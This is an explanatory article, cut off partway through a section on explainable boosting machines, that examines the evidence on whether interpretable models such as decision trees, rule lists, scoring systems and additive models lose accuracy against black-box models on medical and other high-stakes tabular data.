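# Do interpretable models lose accuracy? The evidence from medical and other high-stakes tabular data

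## What is the trade-off said to be, and how would one measure it?

Hospitals, banks and courts keep much of their data about people in tables. Each row describes one person, and each column records one feature, such as age, blood pressure or a diagnosis code. Classification on tabular data means predicting which class a row belongs to. For example, a hospital might use a patient's age, vital signs and laboratory values on admission to predict whether the patient will die within 30 days. An analyst gives a learning algorithm the records and outcomes of past patients. The algorithm returns a model, which is a procedure that turns a new patient's values into a risk of death, such as 12%.

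An interpretable (or transparent) model is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches a prediction. A decision tree sorts each patient through yes-or-no questions to a leaf that holds the prediction. A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules, and the first rule that applies gives the prediction. A scoring system adds up a few whole-number points and converts the total into a risk. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight and converts the sum into a risk. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces the weights with one curve per feature, so that risk can stay flat until age 60 and then climb. Some GAMs also include a few terms that each combine two features. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that learns its curves by boosting, which builds a model through many small corrections.

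A black-box model is too complicated for a person to follow. A random forest averages many decision trees, each grown on a resampled version of the data. Gradient boosting sums many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums. A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on many tables so that it can make predictions on a new table without the usual training.

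Many people who build predictive models believe that a readable model must be less accurate. They expect a points score that a doctor can check on paper to predict less well than a forest of several hundred decision trees. Others call this a myth. The two sides disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use "trade-off" for several different claims.

### How to score a prediction

In this debate, "accuracy" often means predictive performance of any kind. Strictly, it is the share of cases that a model classifies correctly, which requires a cut-off such as "predict death if the risk is above 50%". The AUC (area under the curve), which needs no cut-off, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, here a patient who died, above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

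Two models can tie on accuracy and differ widely on AUC. Take ten invented patients, two of whom died:

| Model | Risks of the two who died | Risks of the eight who survived | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 45%, 30% | 35%, 25%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 10%, 5%, 5% | 80% | 0.94 |
| Scoring system | 40%, 10% | 45%, 30%, 25%, 20%, 15%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 80% | 0.63 |

Neither model gives any patient a risk of death above 50%, so both predict that all ten survive and both are right eight times. The AUC compares each patient who died with each survivor, which makes 16 pairs. In 15 of them, the forest gives the higher risk to the patient who died, while the scoring system does so in 10. That difference would matter to a hospital with one spare intensive-care bed, but accuracy does not measure it.

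Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% die. Ten patients are too few to check this at each level of risk, but each model's risks add up to two expected deaths, which matches the two that occurred. Halving every risk from the forest would leave the ranking unchanged, so the AUC would still be 0.94 and the accuracy still 80%, but the model would now predict one death instead of two. A doctor who weighs a 10% risk of death against the risk of an operation needs that 10% to be correct, and the AUC doesn't measure whether it is. Conversely, a model that assigns 20% to everyone matches the overall death rate exactly but has an AUC of 0.5.

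The accuracy gap is the score of the best black box minus the score of the best interpretable model on the same data. It depends on the metric. For these two models, the gap is zero in accuracy and 0.31 in AUC. It also depends on which patients are in the test set. Adding eight healthy patients to whom both models give a risk of 1% raises the AUCs to 0.97 and 0.81, which roughly halves the gap although neither model has changed. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey by Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), cites a real example from fertility medicine, where many obvious cases in the sample had inflated a black box's reported AUC.

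### Why an added explanation does not settle the matter

One response is to keep the forest and explain its predictions afterwards. Two popular tools that work with any model are SHAP, which splits each prediction into a contribution from every feature, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one patient at a time. Neither changes the black-box model, so its accuracy stays the same and the trade-off seems to disappear.

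Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case against relying on separate explanations of black-box models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019), Rudin argues that if an explanation reproduced everything the black box computes, a hospital could use the explanation without the black box. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and one that agrees with the model for 90% of patients is wrong for the other 10%. It can also match the model's predictions for the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict re-arrest. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Because race correlates with age and criminal history,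 the approximation could track the score well even if COMPAS depended on race only through those correlations.

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) turned explanations of black-box models into predictors in a study with 13 real datasets. They read off each feature's effect as a curve, added the curves up, and tested the sum on unseen cases. Four kinds of black box reached an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.895 for the predictor rebuilt from SHAP and 0.845 for the one from LIME. An additive spline model, which is a GAM fitted directly to the outcomes, reached 0.900, and a plain linear model 0.883. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that a black box with explanations keeps its accuracy and loses little of what the interpretable model would have shown, though they add that they did not measure how well either approach supports auditing or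 contesting decisions.

The gap between 0.917 and 0.895, however, is the part of the black box's performance that the explanation does not convey. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the forest's remaining advantage over the additive models to interactions between features, which a feature-by-feature explanation cannot represent. If a patient's risk depends on such an interaction, the explanation leaves out the reason for the forest's prediction. Someone who wants readable curves could have fitted the GAM instead, which scored slightly higher than the rebuilt predictor. Explaining a forest also does not show how well a transparent model would have done on the same patients, and finding that out requires fitting one.

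### A chart without data, and the reply

In August 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) invited bids for a research programme on explainable AI. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), asserted "an inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability. It said that the best-performing methods, such as deep learning, are often the least explainable, and that the most explainable, such as decision trees, are less accurate. A day later Gunning, the programme's manager, showed bidders the chart that made the idea famous, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016). It plots families of models with prediction accuracy on one axis and explainability on the other. The axes have no units, the points are not based on any dataset, and Gunning labelled the slide "notional". When Gunning and Aha reprinted the chart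 in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), they again called it notional and softened the text to "there seems to be" a tension.

Tabular data was also not DARPA's main concern. Its test problems were recognising events in multimedia data, including video, and controlling simulated autonomous vehicles. But the chart has no note restricting it to those problems, and it includes decision trees and random forests, the standard tools for tabular data.

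The belief that interpretable models are less accurate goes back to at least 2001, when Leo Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Breiman was the statistician who invented random forests and helped create CART, a tree-growing algorithm from 1984. Rudin (2025) recounts the exchange that followed in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, replied that an additive scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same test sample. Breiman answered that the Fair Isaac algorithm was an exception, but Rudin thinks it was the norm.

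The slogan that the trade-off is a myth comes from Rudin's 2018 essay, where one heading rejects the idea that there is "necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability". The essay's supporting claim is narrower and covers problems with "structured data with meaningful features". For these, Rudin wrote, there is "often no significant difference in performance" "after preprocessing" between complex classifiers (deep neural networks, boosted trees, random forests) and much simpler ones (logistic regression, rule lists).

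Each of these phrases limits the claim. "Often" allows for datasets on which the forest performs better. "Structured data with meaningful features" means columns that carry information on their own, like age or serum creatinine. That excludes images and sound, where a single pixel or sample means nothing by itself. Rudin makes a separate, more cautious argument for images. "After preprocessing" assumes somebody has already put work into the table. Rudin also granted that it "could be possible" that some high-stakes domain requires a black box, but reported never having encountered one in years of work on medicine, criminal justice, energy and credit.

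Rudin also argues that interpretability raises accuracy over the life of a project by helping analysts improve their preprocessing. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the results of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Reading the models, however, exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Rudin may well be right, but a comparison on a fixed dataset cannot detect this benefit, because it comes from how analysts work with the data. The benefit is also not evidence that an interpretable model would be more accurate than other models on a fixed dataset.

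In 2021 Rudin and colleagues stated the position more boldly, writing that there is "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff" once one considers the whole process of turning data into knowledge, and that even on static datasets interpretable models do not generally lose accuracy. In 2025 Rudin tied the claim to problems with noisy outcomes, where two rows with identical features can end differently. Predicting death within 30 days is such a problem. In the same essay, Rudin widened the meaning of "simple" to include GAMs and decision trees that a computer has optimized as a whole, and conceded that many noisy problems need more complexity than a linear model has, "but not much more". The wider definition makes the claim easier to satisfy, and the accuracy gap a reader finds in a given table may depend on whether they take logistic regression or a GAM as the interpretable model.

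Neither side of the debate over whether interpretability reduces accuracy has a mathematical proof. In *Shaking up the dogma*, a philosophical analysis, Grote and Buchholz note that computer scientists and philosophers often take the trade-off for granted, and report that they know of no proof of it. They contrast it with a conflict between two definitions of algorithmic fairness, which mathematicians have proved incompatible. A similar proof is hard to imagine here, since accuracy has an exact definition but interpretability means different things in different fields. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) still described the existence of the trade-off as "contentious in the literature". The question is therefore empirical, and the first step is to decide what to measure.

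### Four claims under one name

People who say that interpretable models lose accuracy may mean any of the following:

- (a) The best black box beats the best transparent model on every dataset.
- (b) It does so on average across datasets.
- (c) It does so by enough to matter.
- (d) Within one family of models, forcing a smaller model costs accuracy.

The claim about every dataset is false, because there are counterexamples. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box for predicting loan default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well on those data. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), by Rudin and colleagues, presents a single decision tree that matches the black boxes' accuracy on the same data. COMPAS is a weaker example, though Rudin uses it often. A list of three rules about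 age, sex and prior offences performs about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. But COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin believes that the formula would be readable if published. Its failure to beat three rules is therefore not evidence about random forests.

Showing that interpretable models do not always lose accuracy does not refute DARPA, which wrote only that the best performers are "often" the least explainable. Rudin wrote that there is "often" no significant difference in performance. Both statements can be true of the same collection of datasets.

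Testing the claim about averages requires many datasets, chosen without regard to the results, and equal effort spent tuning both kinds of model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which tests sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets, notes that systematic evaluations remain scarce and often report only aggregate performance. An average gap of 0.01 may come from ten datasets with a gap of 0.01 each, or from nine with no gap and one with a gap of 0.10, and a hospital choosing a model for its own data would want to know which. The measured gap also depends on which models are compared. Selbæk and Hammer's figures give a difference of 0.017 in AUC between the black boxes and the additive model, but they average four black boxes instead of taking the best on each dataset, which probably understates the gap. Their additive model had no two-feature terms, and including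 some might have narrowed the gap.

Whether a gap in accuracy matters depends partly on noise. Rudin holds that on structured data, changing the settings of a single algorithm can often change its score more than switching algorithms does, and that journals favour papers with visible improvements, which encourages researchers to tune the rival methods poorly. Repeated tests on fresh samples can show whether a gap exceeds that noise, but not whether it has any practical value. A difference of 0.017 in AUC means that out of 1,000 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the black box ranks about 17 more correctly. The hospital instead needs to know how many patients would receive different treatment, and how many of those would be better off. Relatedly, Grote and Buchholz define a trade-off as requiring both two goals that cannot both be fully met and a hard choice between them,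 in which each option is better in some relevant respect. By that definition, a measurable difference in AUC is not a trade-off if it changes nobody's treatment, because the choice is then not hard.

The least disputed claim is that smaller models are less accurate than larger ones of the same family. Every decision tree with at most four leaves is also a tree with at most sixteen, so the best tree in the larger set must fit the training data at least as well. On new patients the larger tree can do worse, because it may have learned chance patterns in the training data, but a very small tree usually misses real ones. Rudin and colleagues concede that making a model sparser nearly always reduces its accuracy somewhat, most of all when the model becomes tiny. One can test this by fitting models of increasing size from one family to the same data and scoring each on new cases.

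A curve from such an experiment is easy to mistake for evidence about black boxes because it looks much like DARPA's chart. But a tree with five questions can be less accurate than a tree with thirty, even when the larger tree is as accurate as the forest. Claim (d) would then be true and claim (a) false, and the remaining dispute would be over whether anyone can read thirty questions. The curve also depends on how well the algorithm searched for the best tree of each size. Breiman's B was a grade for the trees that CART could find, and Rudin argues that he mistook it for a grade for decision trees in general.

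## Why do decision trees and rules lose accuracy, and can better search prevent it?

Rudin objects that Breiman evaluated CART, not decision trees in general. This objection distinguishes two reasons a tree can predict badly. The algorithm may fail to find the best tree of a given size, or even the best tree of that size may represent the pattern in the data poorly. Better search helps only with the first problem, so the accuracy it can recover depends on how far CART's trees fall short of the best trees of the same size.

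### How CART grows a tree

CART starts with all training patients in one group and tries every yes-or-no question on them. For a measurement such as age, each possible cut-off is a separate question. CART keeps the question that best separates the patients who died from those who survived, divides the group accordingly, and repeats the procedure inside each part. It stops dividing a group when all its patients had the same outcome or the tree reaches a size limit, and it usually then prunes branches that add little. Each final group, called a leaf, predicts the majority outcome among its training patients or reports the share who died as the risk of death.

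The usual measure of separation is Gini impurity. If a share p of a group died, the impurity is 1 − p² − (1 − p)², which is 0 when everyone had the same outcome and 0.5 when half died. Multiplying by the number of patients, so that large groups count for more, gives 2 × deaths × survivors / patients. Take 100 invented patients, 30 of whom died. Their weighted impurity is 2 × 30 × 70 / 100 = 42. Three questions would divide them as follows:

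| Question | Patients with "yes" | Patients with "no" | Impurity after the split | Errors if the tree stopped here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older than 65? | 40 (24 died) | 60 (6 died) | 19.2 + 10.8 = 30.0 | 22 |
| Raised lactate? | 30 (20 died) | 70 (10 died) | 13.3 + 17.1 = 30.5 | 20 |
| Low blood pressure? | 20 (14 died) | 80 (16 died) | 8.4 + 25.6 = 34.0 | 22 |

CART splits on age because that split leaves the least impurity. It then searches for the next split separately among the 40 older patients and the 60 younger ones, and never changes the split on age. Computer scientists call such an algorithm greedy because it takes the best immediate step without checking which later steps that makes possible.

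The lactate question would give fewer errors if the tree stopped there. CART uses impurity anyway, because counting errors gives a greedy algorithm too little guidance. Suppose a further question divides the 60 younger patients into 20 with five deaths and 40 with one. Most patients in both groups survive, so the tree still predicts survival for all 60 and makes six errors. The question looks worthless by error count, although it has isolated a group with a 25% risk of death. Impurity does fall, from 10.8 to 9.45.

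*Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) used 109 real datasets to compare greedy trees with trees optimized as a whole. The greedy trees predicted new cases significantly better when they used impurity or a similar measure than when they counted errors. The optimized trees did better when they counted errors. Greedy search needs impurity as a workaround, but an algorithm that can do without it should maximize accuracy directly.

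A greedy algorithm can also miss a pattern entirely. Suppose two drugs cancel out each other's side effects, so that patients who take exactly one fall ill, while patients who take both or neither stay well. A tree with a question about one drug and then the other makes no errors. But with 25 patients in each of the four groups, a question about either drug alone produces two groups of 50 in which half fell ill, so impurity does not fall. CART would prefer any irrelevant feature that happened to correlate slightly with illness.

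*Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any depth limit there are data on which a greedy tree does barely better than a coin toss, while the paper's own algorithm is almost perfectly accurate. An older remedy is lookahead, which simulates the next few splits before choosing each one (*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, 2026). Lookahead would solve the two-drug puzzle, but Babbar and colleagues note that researchers in 1995 found cases in which their version of it produced a substantially worse tree than greedy splitting.

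### Instability, steps and sums

Trees have three further weaknesses, which arise from their form as well as from how CART grows them.

Trees are unstable. In the table above, CART split on age first because its impurity was 30.0, compared with 30.5 for lactate. Suppose that one of the 100 patients, a 70-year-old with normal lactate who died, had instead been a 60-year-old with raised lactate who also died. The impurity would then be 31.3 for age and 29.2 for lactate, so CART would start with lactate. Every later question would apply to different groups of patients, and the whole tree might change. A patient's predicted risk therefore depends partly on which other people were in the training data.

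Trees also turn continuous values into steps. Suppose the risk of death rises in a straight line from 5% at age 50 to 45% at age 90, with patients spread evenly over those ages. A tree with one cut, at 70, predicts 15% for everyone below it and 35% for everyone above. A 69-year-old and a 71-year-old, whose true risks are 24% and 26%, therefore get predictions of 15% and 35%. The largest error is 10 percentage points. It falls to 5 points with four leaves and 2.5 with eight, so even with a single feature, halving the error requires twice as many leaves.

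The most serious weakness of trees is that they represent sums badly. If a patient's risk depends on how many of ten yes-or-no factors they have, such as diabetes or a previous stroke, a tree has to check all ten on every path to find the exact count, because any unchecked factor could change it by one. Ten questions produce 2^10 = 1,024 leaves, although only 11 counts are possible, whereas a points score needs ten lines. If the doctor only wants to know whether at least five factors are present, some paths can end early, but the tree still needs 462 leaves.

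A large tree is also hard to estimate. If a hospital has 1,000 patients, a tree with 1,024 leaves has on average less than one patient per leaf to estimate a risk from. A points score uses all 1,000 to estimate the weight of each factor. No search algorithm can fix this, because no smaller tree gives the count. Van der Linden and colleagues observed the effect in artificial data whose true rule was a weighted sum. Greedy trees without a size limit predicted those data better than optimized trees of limited depth, but they were much larger, and more training data made them even larger while improving accuracy only slightly.

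### How forests and boosting get around these weaknesses

A random forest mainly treats the instability. Imagine drawing many training samples, growing a tree on each, and recording the risk that each tree gives to one particular patient. Call the variance of those predictions σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the predictions of any two trees in a forest. The variance of an average of B trees is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by B²:

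[Bσ² + B(B − 1)ρσ²] / B² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B

Suppose a single tree's prediction has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so σ² = 100, and the correlation between trees is ρ = 0.3. Averaging ten trees reduces the variance to 30 + 7 = 37, and averaging 500 reduces it to 30.1, a standard deviation of about 5.5 points. Adding more trees barely reduces it further, because the term ρσ² does not depend on the number of trees. Making the trees less alike does reduce that term. Resampling the data makes them somewhat less alike, and a forest also considers only a random subset of the features at each split. If that lowered ρ to 0.1 without making the individual trees worse, 500 trees would have a variance of 10.2 and a standard deviation of 3.2 points.

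Averaging many trees also smooths the steps in their predictions. One tree may split age at 62, another at 67 and a third at 71, and the average of several hundred such trees is close to a curve. However, understanding one prediction then means following several hundred paths.

Boosting addresses this weakness by adding many small trees together. It starts from a constant prediction, such as the overall death rate, grows a small tree to predict the errors, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the prediction, and repeats this on the errors that remain. Ten trees with one question each, or 20 leaves in total, can exactly represent a count of ten risk factors. EBMs are based on the idea that if each tree uses only one feature, the total is a set of readable curves, one per feature. Gradient boosting normally lets each tree use several features, so it can capture interactions, but the total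 is much harder to read.

### Searching for the best rule list

Greedy search can be replaced altogether. Since about 2017, several groups have written algorithms that look for the best small model of a given type and prove that they have found it. Most of them minimize the same kind of quantity:

training error + λ × size

Training error is the share of training cases the model misclassifies, size is the number of rules or leaves, and λ is a penalty the analyst sets. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must correct more than 1% of the training cases to be worth including.

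CORELS, an algorithm that Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) presented in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, does this for rule lists. It starts with a set of candidate conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". Their main experiment used about 122 of these, which can form some 25 billion different ordered lists of five rules. CORELS uses a method called branch and bound to avoid checking most of them. Suppose λ is 0.005, the best complete list so far scores 0.350, and a partial list of three rules already misclassifies 34% of all cases. Later rules cannot correct those errors, because the first rule that applies to a case decides it. Every extension of the partial list must therefore score at least 0.34 + 3 × 0.005 = 0.355, which is worse than 0.350, so CORELS discards them all at once.

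Several other bounds shrink the search. If two people have identical features but different outcomes, any model must get one of them wrong, which sets a minimum error before the search begins. If several partial lists contain the same rules in different orders, only the most accurate order is worth extending. With all its shortcuts, CORELS evaluated about 26 million partial lists and finished in about a minute. Without the bound based on identical people, it ran out of memory after more than two hours. It typically found the best list in about a second and spent the rest of the minute proving that no better one existed. The proof applies to the training data and the candidate conditions that the analyst supplied, and does not directly establish accuracy on new people.

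The experiment concerned COMPAS, the proprietary score for predicting re-arrest. Angelino and colleagues used records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would face a new charge within two years. A typical list from CORELS predicted "yes" for:

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences,
- anyone with more than three prior offences,

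and "no" for everyone else. In ten-fold cross-validation, which trains on nine tenths of the data and tests on the remaining tenth in turn, such lists were right for 66.5% of people. COMPAS, which requires answers to more than 130 questions, was right for 66.0%, counting a medium or high score as a "yes". Always predicting "no" would have been right for about 54%.

This is strong evidence that Broward County gained little accuracy from those 130 questions. COMPAS is not a machine-learning model, so the evidence about black boxes comes from the other learning algorithms in the same experiment, which included random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines. None of them differed significantly from CORELS in accuracy. But Angelino and colleagues ran them at their default settings and on the same 13 yes-or-no features, with age reduced to a few bands. A forest cannot use the difference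 between ages 27 and 44 if both fall into one band. CART also did as well as CORELS, so optimal search did not improve accuracy on these data.

Other studies of recidivism have found similar results. Angelino and colleagues cite three earlier studies that found no advantage for complex models on other datasets. They also cite a later study by Dressel and Farid (2018), in which logistic regression on just age and prior convictions performed about as well as COMPAS. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2022) found that interpretable models could predict about as well as random forests and boosted trees on records from Florida and Kentucky. In recidivism data, a few features seem to carry most of the available signal, and much of the outcome seems to be unpredictable from the records.

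On COMPAS, CORELS also returned nearly the same rules for all ten training sets, and the lists were identical when it could use only age and prior offences. With smaller penalties on length, the lists grew longer and varied more. Limiting a model's size can therefore reduce the instability that a forest reduces by averaging, if a short list is enough for the problem.

### Searching for the best tree

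Trees are harder to optimize than rule lists because there are many more possible trees. Finding the best one is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly. With 50 yes-or-no features, a worst-case search has to solve on the order of 100 million subproblems for trees of depth four and 10 billion for depth five.

*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) presents GOSDT, an algorithm that finds the tree with the lowest score, defined as training error plus λ for every leaf. Splitting on age and then lactate can produce the same group of patients as splitting on lactate and then age, so GOSDT finds the best subtree for that group once and reuses it. It also keeps a lower and an upper limit on the score that each possible split can reach. If no tree that starts with age can score below 0.25, and the search has already found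 a tree starting with lactate that scores 0.24, GOSDT drops every tree that starts with age. It can optimize AUC and several other measures as well as accuracy.

Continuous measurements are the main obstacle to finding the best tree. A laboratory value with 5,000 distinct results offers 4,999 possible cut-offs, and each one adds a yes-or-no feature to the search. Earlier algorithms reduced this number by skipping cut-offs between neighbouring patients with the same outcome. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset on which this lowers the best achievable training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. A tree that is "optimal" among the remaining cut-offs can therefore be less accurate than one that uses the cut-offs removed before the search.

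A black box model can narrow the search for an accurate small tree. In *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles*, McTavish, Zhong and colleagues (2021) first fit boosted trees and then restrict GOSDT to the cut-offs that those trees need. The search also stops working on a group of patients once its subtree is as accurate as the boosted trees on that group. This reduces running time by several orders of magnitude, and in many of their experiments the resulting small tree matched the black box's accuracy.

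A small tree is not guaranteed to match a boosted model. McTavish and colleagues also calculate a depth at which a single tree has at least the capacity of a boosted model, meaning the variety of patterns it can fit. For a boosted model of 100 trees of depth three, a depth of 15 is enough, and a tree that deep can have 32,768 leaves. They call the bound conservative, and real data rarely require the boosted model's full capacity. But a small tree may still have too little capacity for a particular dataset, so the match has to be checked on each one.

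Much of the work since then has aimed to make the search faster. SPLIT, an algorithm from Babbar and colleagues, searches fully near the root and greedily near the leaves. They had found that good trees mostly make greedy choices near the leaves, where few patients and few further splits remain. On a bicycle rental dataset, SPLIT took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for GOSDT, with negligible loss of accuracy.

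*Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (Tu and Fan, 2026) merges patients who have the same outcome and the same values on the features under consideration. Ten yes-or-no features and two outcomes allow at most 2,048 distinct records, so 100,000 patients can be reduced to at most 2,048 weighted records without changing the best tree. This made an existing optimal-tree program up to 121 times faster. A second version handles larger sets of features by repeatedly revising a short list of candidate features, but it no longer guarantees finding the best tree overall. It predicted about as well as other optimal-tree methods, and better in some comparisons.

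Other groups have focused on continuous features. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) addresses the problem that the usual kind of search, if stopped early, can produce a worse tree than a greedy method. *ArborEnum* (2026) extends the search from one best tree to all nearly optimal ones.

### How much accuracy does better search recover?

Some published comparisons report that optimal trees are one or two percentage points more accurate than CART, a greedy method, while others report that CART is more accurate. Van der Linden and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to whether the studies limited CART's depth. Optimal trees had an advantage in studies that held CART to the same depth, but not in studies that let CART grow freely. Poor tuning also contributed, because an optimal tree without a well-chosen size limit can fit chance patterns more closely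 than a greedy tree does.

They then ran both kinds of comparison, tuning both methods and giving both the same yes-or-no versions of the features. With the depth limited to three, four or five, the optimal trees were on average 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 percentage points more accurate than CART's on new cases. Without a depth limit, CART had the highest average accuracy, marginally ahead of the optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were five times as large. These are averages, and Babbar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the difference at equal size reached 10 points on some datasets.

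More training data does not make CART's trees as small as optimal trees. On artificial data generated from a tree with eight leaves, both methods eventually reached 100% accuracy, but CART used 11 leaves. When van der Linden and colleagues limited CART to a depth of four, one more than the true tree needs, its accuracy levelled off at about 98%. On a real dataset about electricity prices, with 10,000 training cases, an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a CART tree with over a hundred. On still larger training sets, unlimited CART was more accurate than the eight-leaf trees, but its trees grew to as many as tens of thousands of nodes.

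*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* independently compared ordinary greedy trees, with a maximum depth of six, with the version of GOSDT that takes its guesses from boosted trees. Across 79 binary classification datasets, the GOSDT trees were much smaller and predicted about as well, though the greedy trees were slightly better. GOSDT took about 100 times longer to train.

The slight edge for greedy trees has several possible causes. The study scored models by F1, which combines the share of actual positives that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. GOSDT was unusually sensitive to class imbalance, where one outcome is rare, as expected if it was minimizing the number of errors. When 5% of patients die, most patients in a group with a 40% risk of death still survive. The tree would predict survival for them whether or not it separated them from the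 rest, so separating them corrects no errors. GOSDT was also limited to 300 seconds for each final model. With more time or a different objective, it might have matched the greedy trees, but a large advantage in accuracy seems unlikely.

These results count against the argument that trees lose accuracy only because CART is old. The argument does hold for small trees. CART's accuracy with eight leaves, for example, underestimates what an eight-leaf tree can achieve, usually by a point or two and occasionally by much more. A CART tree can also be larger than the problem requires. Rudin and colleagues show a standard test problem on which CART grew 16 leaves and GOSDT needed nine.

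But CART's age explains little of the accuracy gap between the most accurate single tree and a forest. On most datasets, CART with no size limit already predicts about as well as the best optimal trees anyone can currently compute. So where a forest beats a well-tuned CART tree by several points, better search for a single tree probably won't close most of the gap. The more likely causes are that single trees are unstable, predict in steps and represent sums of effects poorly, and reducing these problems requires a different kind of model. The main benefit of optimal search is a much shorter tree with about the same accuracy, which is valuable if people are going to read it.

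### Changing the form of the model

Scoring systems are one alternative, since they represent sums directly. People traditionally build them by fitting a logistic regression and rounding the weights to whole numbers, which can make the model much less accurate. Suppose four risk factors have weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.2. Rounding gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which drops the first three factors even though together they matter as much as the fourth. Multiplying by 2.5 before rounding gives 1, 1, 1 and 3, which preserves the proportions exactly.

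RiskSLIM, which Ustun and Rudin (2019) describe in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, searches over whole-number points from the start. It minimizes the logistic loss, which heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions, plus a penalty for every feature with non-zero points. Ten features with points from −5 to 5 allow about 26 billion scores. To narrow the search, RiskSLIM approximates the curved loss from below with flat planes. When even this underestimate is worse than the best score found so far, RiskSLIM can discard a whole range of point values. If the search finishes, RiskSLIM can certify that its score is the best on the training data, but larger problems may take a long time.

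*FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that is faster but provides no certificate. It builds up small sets of features step by step, keeping several promising sets at each stage. For each set it tries a range of multipliers, like the 2.5 above, and then rounds the weights one by one so as to keep the loss low. It returns several good scores, so a doctor can choose one whose features make clinical sense. Researchers have since built intensive-care scores with such methods. However, a points score has the opposite weakness from a tree. It could not represent the two drugs that cancel out each other's side effects unless somebody added "takes exactly one of the two" as a feature.

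Two methods from medicine keep the form of a tree but borrow from boosting. After CART splits a group, it fits each branch using only the patients in that branch, so later splits quickly have less data. In *MediBoost* (2016), Valdes, Luna and colleagues also use patients outside the branch, giving less weight to those who fit it worse. MediBoost significantly outperformed standard tree algorithms on 11 of 13 medical classification problems, and its accuracy was comparable to that of forests and boosted trees.

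*Building More Accurate Decision Trees with the Additive Tree* (Luna, Gennatas and colleagues, 2019) generalized the idea with a single parameter that sets how much weight patients outside a branch keep. The method is CART if they keep none, and it is equivalent to boosting with one-question trees if every patient counts equally everywhere. Intermediate settings could outperform both. In the boosting case, though, every branch at a given depth contains the same question. A tree of ten such questions again has 1,024 leaves, and the model is easier to read as a sum.

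## How close do additive models come to black boxes?

A points score represents sums well, but each risk factor can only contribute a fixed number of points. A generalized additive model (GAM) keeps the sum and gives every feature a curve instead. With optional two-feature terms, its general form is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome such as death is the probability p. The link function g converts p to a scale on which contributions can be added, usually the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). β₀ is a baseline, each fᵢ is the curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of features, which an analyst can draw as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

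The patient below is invented, but the contributions for age and temperature come from a pneumonia model that Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

| Term | Patient's value | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −2.20 |
| Age | 86 | +0.35 |
| Temperature | 41.6 °C | +1.00 |
| Breathing rate | 24 per minute | −0.10 |
| Age and breathing rate together | 86 and 24 | +0.05 |
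| All other terms | | −0.10 |
| Total | | −1.00 |

The risk of death is 1 / (1 + e^1.00), or 26.9%. Without the fever, the total would be −2.00, a risk of 11.9%. Adding 1 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, but the fever's effect on the risk depends on the patient's total without it. For a healthier patient with a total of −4.00, the same fever would raise the risk only from 1.8% to 4.7%. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so a positive contribution means that the feature's value raises the patient's risk above the baseline.

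### How an EBM learns its curves

Statisticians traditionally fit GAMs with splines, which are smooth curves made of joined pieces. An EBM builds its curves from small trees instead. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues introduced it in *InterpretML* (2019), a paper about their software package of the same name.

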